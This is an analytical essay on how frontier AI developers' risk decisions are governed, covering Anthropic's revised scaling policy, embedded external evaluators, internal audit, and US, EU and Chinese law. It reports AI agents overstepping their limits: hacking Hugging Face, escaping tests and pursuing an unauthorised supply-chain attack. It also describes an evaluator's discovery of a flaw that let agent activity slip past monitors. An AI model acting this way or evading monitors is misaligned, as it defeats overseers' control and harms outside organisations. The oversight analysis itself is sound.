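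He also expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor persuade others that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He writes that a company that paused alone then would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly said that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads (Quartz, 2026).

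Karnofsky doesn't rule out a company pausing alone. He has a private document on when that might be right, but has little confidence that he could turn it into a good rule. He prefers targets that people believe they can hit, and compares this to a runner who goes faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He thinks reports can restrain a company too. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff discussing changes to the filters often pointed out that they'd have to explain the change in the next update.

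His most persuasive point is about pressure, since a company that fears its own test results will probably test badly. But the same pressure arises whenever a finding has serious consequences, including when it leads to a voluntary pause. Anthropic reduced the pressure by making the consequences milder. It could also have let people who wouldn't suffer the consequences make the finding.

### Whether the old text was a promise

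Much of the criticism concerns trust. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. His best evidence is an exchange from 2023. A critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear. Hubinger quoted the passage in which Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

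Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace how the clause expanded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

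The text was conditional, but many readers took it as unconditional, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The escape clause applied only if a rival was passing the threshold or close to it, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic pass it first. That is a large change, even though Anthropic had the right to edit the document.

Few of these critics think Anthropic should have kept a rule it no longer believed in. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agrees with dropping it, but thinks the company should be accountable for having made the promise. He also wants the company to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause, for reasons that don't depend on the policy.

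The other main objection is that Anthropic now has mostly itself to satisfy. Mowshowitz expects the company to offer "reasonable-to-us arguments", accept them and launch, using competition as an excuse for almost anything. Anthropic still commits to its present protections and to publishing reports, so he goes too far when he writes that only statements of intent remain. But those commitments don't specify when to stop, which the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive usually decide themselves.

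Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were rather negative at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind; used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down its own contribution to the risk; or dropped the commitment openly. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They value the reports for covering internal models and explaining decisions to proceed.

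They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their promises without adding any transparency. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have made by itself, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. Their absence is harder to excuse because both would leave room for judgement.

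### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it may pause whenever it sees fit, and later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside review of a report. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it promised to disclose every redaction but stopped giving fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive the unredacted versions.

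Flexibility hasn't always made Anthropic's policy adapt faster. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned hacking, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment, and that the company didn't explain why. The July version still had no hacking threshold. Less than two months later, OpenAI said that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking.

Anthropic rewrote the research threshold twice. To meet it, AI progress must now run at double the pace expected without significant help from AI and double the fastest sustained pace seen without that help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase. On 8 July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. METR later found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk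 of catastrophe from them was low. A company that narrows a threshold it may be about to cross invites suspicion, even if the new definition is better.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it declared the threshold met in a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Karnofsky had warned that under the old policy a finding much like this one would force a pause or slowdown. The declaration supports his view that candour gets easier when the consequences are smaller. But Anthropic made it in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement. The company was still working out the implications.

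### What would count against discretion

A company that judged each case honestly would sometimes decide against its own interests. If it launched every model it reviewed, even when its safety staff advised waiting, that would be strong evidence that its reviews had become a formality. If the staff had never advised waiting, an unbroken run of approvals wouldn't prove much, because the models might all have been safe enough. It would also count against letting companies judge each case if a company kept loosening its goals as they came due, or if users kept running into failures that its testers had warned about.

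Anthropic has a good record on its goals so far, though it assesses its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, almost three months early, the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The target was for the system to match or beat everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses.

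Anthropic has also shown some restraint. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

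Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August were already some evidence against that prediction. Anthropic's delay is better evidence for discretion, because none of the company's promises clearly required it.

In April, Mowshowitz set a harder test, promising to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks is short for an extended pause, and the cost is uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors reward a delay, the delay is weaker evidence of what the company would do when waiting meant losing customers to OpenAI.

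Companies could make this much easier to judge by publishing a list of every time a safety adviser recommended delay and what the executives did. Tarn's list would have shown that its adviser recommended waiting in September and that the chief executive accepted little of that advice.

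## The view that outsiders should check the decisions

But Tarn would write that list itself and could record its adviser's warning as a minor comment. Supporters of outside checks want somebody who doesn't work for Tarn to read the warning, look at the logs and publish the findings. The chief executive would still decide whether to sell the agent.

### Why check without taking over

This view accepts much of the case for company judgement. But outsiders can't tell good judgement from bad without knowing the evidence behind it, and a company can't publish all of that evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this evidence privately to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

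An evaluator's mistakes also do less harm when the decision stays with the company. If an evaluator wrongly calls a model dangerous, the company can answer the criticism and carry on, whereas a regulator making the same mistake could hold up a useful product for months. A company can also invite evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same or for a law to require it.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's monitors and procedures as on the model. An outsider with a copy of Tarn's agent could have tested it for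 weeks without learning that Tarn didn't log what the agent read.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Banks and listed companies have long had them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what internal auditors could do at a frontier AI developer. They could examine the model, including whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it behaves; the systems around it, such as access controls and logs; or the company's governance, including who can override a safety decision. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance to last longest. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen only once for about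 every three releases.

In principle, the auditor can see everything, from incident reports to code, and can interview staff. A company can also hire outside specialists for part of the work and give them less access. The company pays either way. The findings go to the board rather than the public, and the board settles any disagreement between the auditor and management.

An auditor would probably have found the gap in Tarn's logs, because auditors routinely check that a system's logs record what matters. But if the board wanted the September launch as badly as the chief executive did, customers would never have heard about the gap.

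Outside checks on frontier developers' decisions are still mostly a proposal. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking these companies' governance or compliance with their own safety policies, as opposed to specific technical claims. Anthropic has since given employees a way to ask informally about possible breaches of its policy, but this only helps with problems somebody has already noticed.

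### External review of risk reports

In an external review, the company writes down why it thinks its risks are acceptable, and an outsider assesses the argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could also judge what the public version left out. Anthropic publishes the report, and METR, which raises money from donors, publishes the review.

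METR doesn't always agree with Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear. Two months later, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR thought the survey's size and wording made it weak evidence about overall risk. METR could publish this conclusion, but it had no power over any model.

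The best evidence for this kind of review comes from Anthropic's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who read both versions could have noticed the difference, which mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires a doubling.

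The reviewer still starts from the company's argument and the evidence the company chooses to share. The report that METR criticised in May relied substantially on unpublished evidence, only some of which Anthropic had shown to METR. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

When METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published, the company reported which of METR's recommendations it had applied and why. Readers can therefore judge a disagreement for themselves. But METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI also had a reference to a confidential draft removed from the review, and said the review's conclusions had not changed.

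### Embedded assessments before and after the September promises

Embedded evaluators can look for problems that the company hasn't written about. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employee found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. One could make Anthropic's systems misclassify its agents' activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider testing the model remotely would almost certainly have missed it.

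The second attempt went less well. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In a September essay that also called for slower AI development, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving permanent evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Companies that signed the White House Accord, including Anthropic, made a vaguer promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

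Anthropic moved first. In October it gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

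OpenAI announced its four assessors in November. Apollo Research is studying whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR is studying misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

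Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

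Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports other gaps. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI's internal models can reach Slack, so in this respect they have more access than the people checking them. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

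### How much the public learns

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first big test of publication. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic had probably about doubled the speed at which its models improved on well-specified tasks. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since few people worried about AI want to help every developer speed it up.

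Readers still have to trust METR. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't suggest better interpretations of evidence they haven't seen.

OpenAI's terms are stricter in places. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls permissions like this "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

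Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower arrangement. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The company would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. However, they mention that a contract could let the company withdraw before the evaluators publish. That would undo much of the arrangement's benefit, because a company expecting a bad report could withdraw to avoid it.

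### Money, security and expertise

Evaluators depend on the company for access as well as money. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who work inside it, and a company could decline to invite a critical evaluator back. An evaluator who wants to keep their access might soften a finding without being asked. Transluce's answer is to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This lets readers see what was refused, but it can't show them whether an evaluator softened a finding.

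Funding may become a bigger problem as the work grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. It later set out criteria under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets that standard will depend on the financial arrangements, and a large partnership makes independence harder to demonstrate.

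Security is also a fair objection. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during hacking tests at two outside testing partners. In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain.

Both cases count against careless outside testing more than against embedding. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators on company premises can use company computers and locked rooms, whereas remote evaluators often need login details that a hacker could steal. A contract could make evaluators wait before joining a rival, to stop them taking secrets there. With a long enough wait, they might pose less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move to a competitor at once.

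The shortage of skilled evaluators can't be fixed quickly. METR reviews Anthropic's reports, works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so a mistake in its methods could affect the public's view of both companies. Staff who spend months at one developer also have less time to test other models. Rules that protect independence make the shortage worse, because many people who understand frontier development have worked for a frontier developer or soon will.

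An evaluator can hardly say that a company's monitoring is poor without some idea of what good monitoring looks like. Shared standards would also let new evaluators spend less time inventing their own tests and arguing over terms. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. In October, AISI published its view of the emerging challenges for frontier developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*.

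### Checking without the power to stop

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Defenders can reply that publicity puts some pressure on companies. Anthropic declared its research threshold met five days after METR published its November assessment, although the timing alone doesn't show that METR changed anyone's mind. Charnock and colleagues would make one senior employee responsible for the company's response and send serious unresolved concerns to the board. They also want a government body to eventually hear the worst cases.

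In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time, and must answer for failing to do so. By this standard, an evaluator who can only warn doesn't have control. They propose three measures.

Under their first measure, the company names an owner for every consequential decision and records the decision before acting. The record covers who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course. The public sees a summary with the owner's name, but the objectors stay anonymous so that junior staff can speak up. At Tarn, the chief executive's name would have appeared beside the overruled warning. After a serious failure, a public review would examine whether the owner had disclosed the evidence and answered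 the warnings, not just whether things had turned out badly.

The second measure would make the embedded evaluator a supervisor with the authority to block a training run above a set amount of computing power, the release of a model above a set level of ability, or the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. A common fund, financed by all participating developers, would pay the supervisors, so no developer would pay its own.

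The third is a pair of published figures for each generation of models, showing how long the company took to build it and how long an independent team took to finish a review defined in advance. If a company builds each model in 100 days and each review takes 120, its next model will be ready before the team has finished checking the current one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to say beforehand which checks it must finish before the next step, with the two figures serving as a warning that it is falling behind. They don't claim that a long review makes a model safe.

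All of this is a proposal. The main evidence from AI is a delay at OpenAI, where engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues reasonably conclude that companies should record such delays, but they accept that one case can't establish a proper ratio between building and checking. OpenAI's engineers had plenty of access, so the case also shows that access alone is not enough. Most of the paper's other support comes from older institutions such as bank supervision, which it presents as analogies rather than evidence. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

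The record and the two figures are worth trying soon, because a company could publish both without slowing down or revealing how its models work. But executives who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, and a company could improve its figures by narrowing the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge both risks, and want the supervisor, once one exists, to keep the figures.

The supervisor is a much bigger change. One of the main attractions of checking is that a company can answer a wrong finding and carry on, and this would be lost because a mistaken stop could delay a developer by months. To avoid penalising whichever company signs first, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the stops on training and release take effect only once enough developers had agreed. But a developer facing a very expensive stop could still leave the agreement or move the work elsewhere, and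 Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need legislation.

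## The view that governments should set limits and be able to order a stop

A voluntary agreement binds only the developers that sign it, and any of them can leave. Supporters of public authority think some decisions about AI are too important to leave to such agreements. They want governments to set limits that no company can opt out of, and many also want an official who can order a company to stop.

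### Why companies might not deserve the last word

If a frontier model helped somebody start a pandemic, most of the victims would not be its developer's customers. The shareholders could lose no more than they had invested, but they would keep the profits if nothing went wrong. So a risk can be worth taking for the company but terrible for everyone else. The threat of lawsuits doesn't correct this when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

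In some other dangerous industries, governments don't leave comparable decisions to companies. Kwon and Casper mention that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial plans to a regulator before testing. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision on whether the company's own model is too dangerous.

A law can also bind every competitor in a country at once. Karnofsky's objection to a company pausing alone was that its rivals would carry on and find it easier to raise money and recruit. That objection mostly disappears if the rivals have to pause too, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for national legislation. It still applies to foreign rivals, because an American law can't make a Chinese developer pause.

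This leaves open how much power a government needs. It could require companies only to disclose what they do, or also to follow certain procedures, such as assessing risks before a launch. It could make them wait for official approval before launching, or let them launch freely but keep the power to order a stop in an emergency. It could also own the developers or direct their work. Someone can reasonably support emergency orders but oppose requiring a permit for every launch.

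### What the law requires now

California mainly requires disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

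The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to give details such as the company's owners and contacts, but not to show that its models are safe,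 so the requirement only resembles a licence. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. People harmed by a model can't sue under the act.

The European Union goes further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

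China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures in force since August 2023, concern illegal content more than catastrophic risk. A company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

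| Decision | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems to build or release | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Publish a risk summary by release; in New York, file a statement before development | Pass a security assessment before some public launches |
| What data and tools to grant | Reassess risk if new tools materially change what a model can do | Secure unreleased weights; no set limits on a model's access | Use lawful training data; no specific rule on agents' tools |
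| How much autonomy to grant | No set limit, but autonomy counts when assessing risk | No set limit; explain how the company manages models that evade oversight internally | No specific limit |
| How to detect failures | Track and report serious incidents | Report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report illegal content |
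| When to intervene | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The attorney general can sue for penalties | Regulators can suspend a service |

The laws therefore leave decisions about permissions and autonomy almost entirely to the companies. Neither American law gives an official a clear power to halt a model because it is dangerous, but both can make a company's promises enforceable. If a developer's framework requires a pause and the developer carries on, the attorney general can seek a penalty, although the developer may have rewritten the framework first.

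The American definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under that wording, California may not have required OpenAI to report July's break-in at Hugging Face.

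### How OpenAI turns legal duties into procedure

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI's staff sort models into three tiers of risk. In hacking, a Tier 1 model helps mainly with known methods. A Tier 2 model lets a small organisation automate attacks on a scale it couldn't otherwise manage. The description of Tier 3 closely matches the Critical threshold that Astra crossed. OpenAI has similar tiers for weapons and for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

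Staff test each model and judge the remaining risk much as they do under the Preparedness Framework. The results go into a report on the model. At least every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip an update if it expects to release a more capable model within a month.

OpenAI also has a procedure for incidents. A warning may come from an automatic monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff first decide whether it describes a real safety incident and how severe it is. A response team contains the problem and looks for the cause, and OpenAI checks which laws require a report and by when. Under the framework, OpenAI's American operating company is legally responsible for compliance in California, and an Irish subsidiary, whose own board oversees the risks, is legally responsible for compliance with the EU code.

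The law has changed which risks OpenAI covers, as well as how it documents them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal compliance framework includes harmful manipulation because the EU code lists it as a systemic risk. The change is modest so far, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not set detailed tiers for it. OpenAI also still decides how much risk is acceptable, which the EU code allows.

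### Models that never leave the company

The Frontier Governance Framework applies to OpenAI's released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", where they might get around oversight. That seems narrower than SB 53, which requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives evasion of oversight as one example.

Kwon and Casper examined SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law in January 2026. The first two require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model might begin as an experiment, and hundreds of employees might gradually come to rely on it, without any clear date on which the duty began.

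A company also decides largely for itself when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February through more training and new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to disclose. The company might report the increase in its next quarterly summary, but California and New York require only the summary, not the test results behind it, and neither state can independently check it.

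EU regulators also have limited information about models that companies use only internally. A developer must give them a detailed report when it puts a model on the market, but for an internal model it mainly provides a general description of its safety procedures. Regulators should still learn of serious incidents, but before one happens they may know little about what the model can do.

Kwon and Casper describe several possible remedies without recommending one. A law could apply once a model does work that the company relies on, or once it can reach sensitive systems. These conditions closely match the danger, but regulators would depend on what the company reports. A law could instead apply once a company has used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. Regulators could check that more easily, but the law would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A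 measurable limit seems the better starting point, since current laws already depend heavily on companies' descriptions of themselves. Kwon and Casper also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it complies internally, which would probably worry a large developer more than a $1 million penalty.

Charnock and colleagues propose what the reports on internal models should contain. Besides details of autonomy and human review, they want developers to disclose:

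- how an internal model compares with the ones customers can use, including its scores on tests of AI research
- what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to models that do sensitive work, such as research or generating training data
- which safeguards apply, and whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors
- roughly how many employees can use the model, and how senior they are

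Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They accept that some disclosures could do harm. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, its rivals might rush to do the same. They would therefore have companies publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This division is sensible, but the regulator would need staff who can tell whether the details are right.

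### The Commission's inquiries

In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after agents at both companies broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The case may soon show how far EU law applies to what companies do internally.

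On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So as of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation or found that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law.

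The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act covers the two incidents. Both happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach for this reason. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code partly supports that reading, because it requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development. But the code only interprets the Act and can't extend it. If the exemption covers these tests, the EU may be unable to fine a developer for letting an unreleased model attack somebody, though it can fine one for neglecting its paperwork at launch.

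### Licences, emergency orders and state control

The United States has no federal system for approving models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reported that President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework for security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing. Several members of Congress want much more federal oversight than the order provides.

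In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without complying. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the fines at $1 million a day or more. Kwon and Casper found that the bill's ban on release can't restrain a company that does not release its model. Officials can demand information about such a model only if they know it exists.

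Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed one of the strictest limits on AI of any American politicians. Their bill, unveiled in September 2026, would permanently ban "superintelligence" and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that developers would then need permits from a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could inspect their data centres. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the incoming Democratic majority to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda.

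The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do, since they use the word for something far beyond human ability. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A permanent ban in these terms might therefore cover a product already on sale, which is a much larger step than preventing a future danger.

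An emergency power would interfere less with ordinary launches. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on one in September. Their draft would also give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's governor has raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch". A switch would help only if the law also specified who could use it and on what evidence.

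The federal government can already impose some restrictions on a particular model. Mills reported that in June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. This was apparently the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The letter shows that officials can act quickly under an existing law, but export controls are a poor substitute for the power to order a stop, because they restrict who abroad may receive a model and leave its developer free to keep using it at home.

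Supporters of state direction have had very different aims. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Others want a single international laboratory with a monopoly on the most dangerous work, so that nobody has to race. Public control removes the shareholders' interest in going ahead, but a government that sees AI as a weapon may be as reluctant to stop as a company.

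### Slow rules, scarce experts and powerful officials

Legislation moves slowly compared with AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model every 110 days, which would mean about five new models in that time. The threshold of 10^26 operations could also become a poor guide to danger as developers learn to get more ability from less computing power. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the duties in law and letting a regulator update the technical details. California has partly done this. A state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them.

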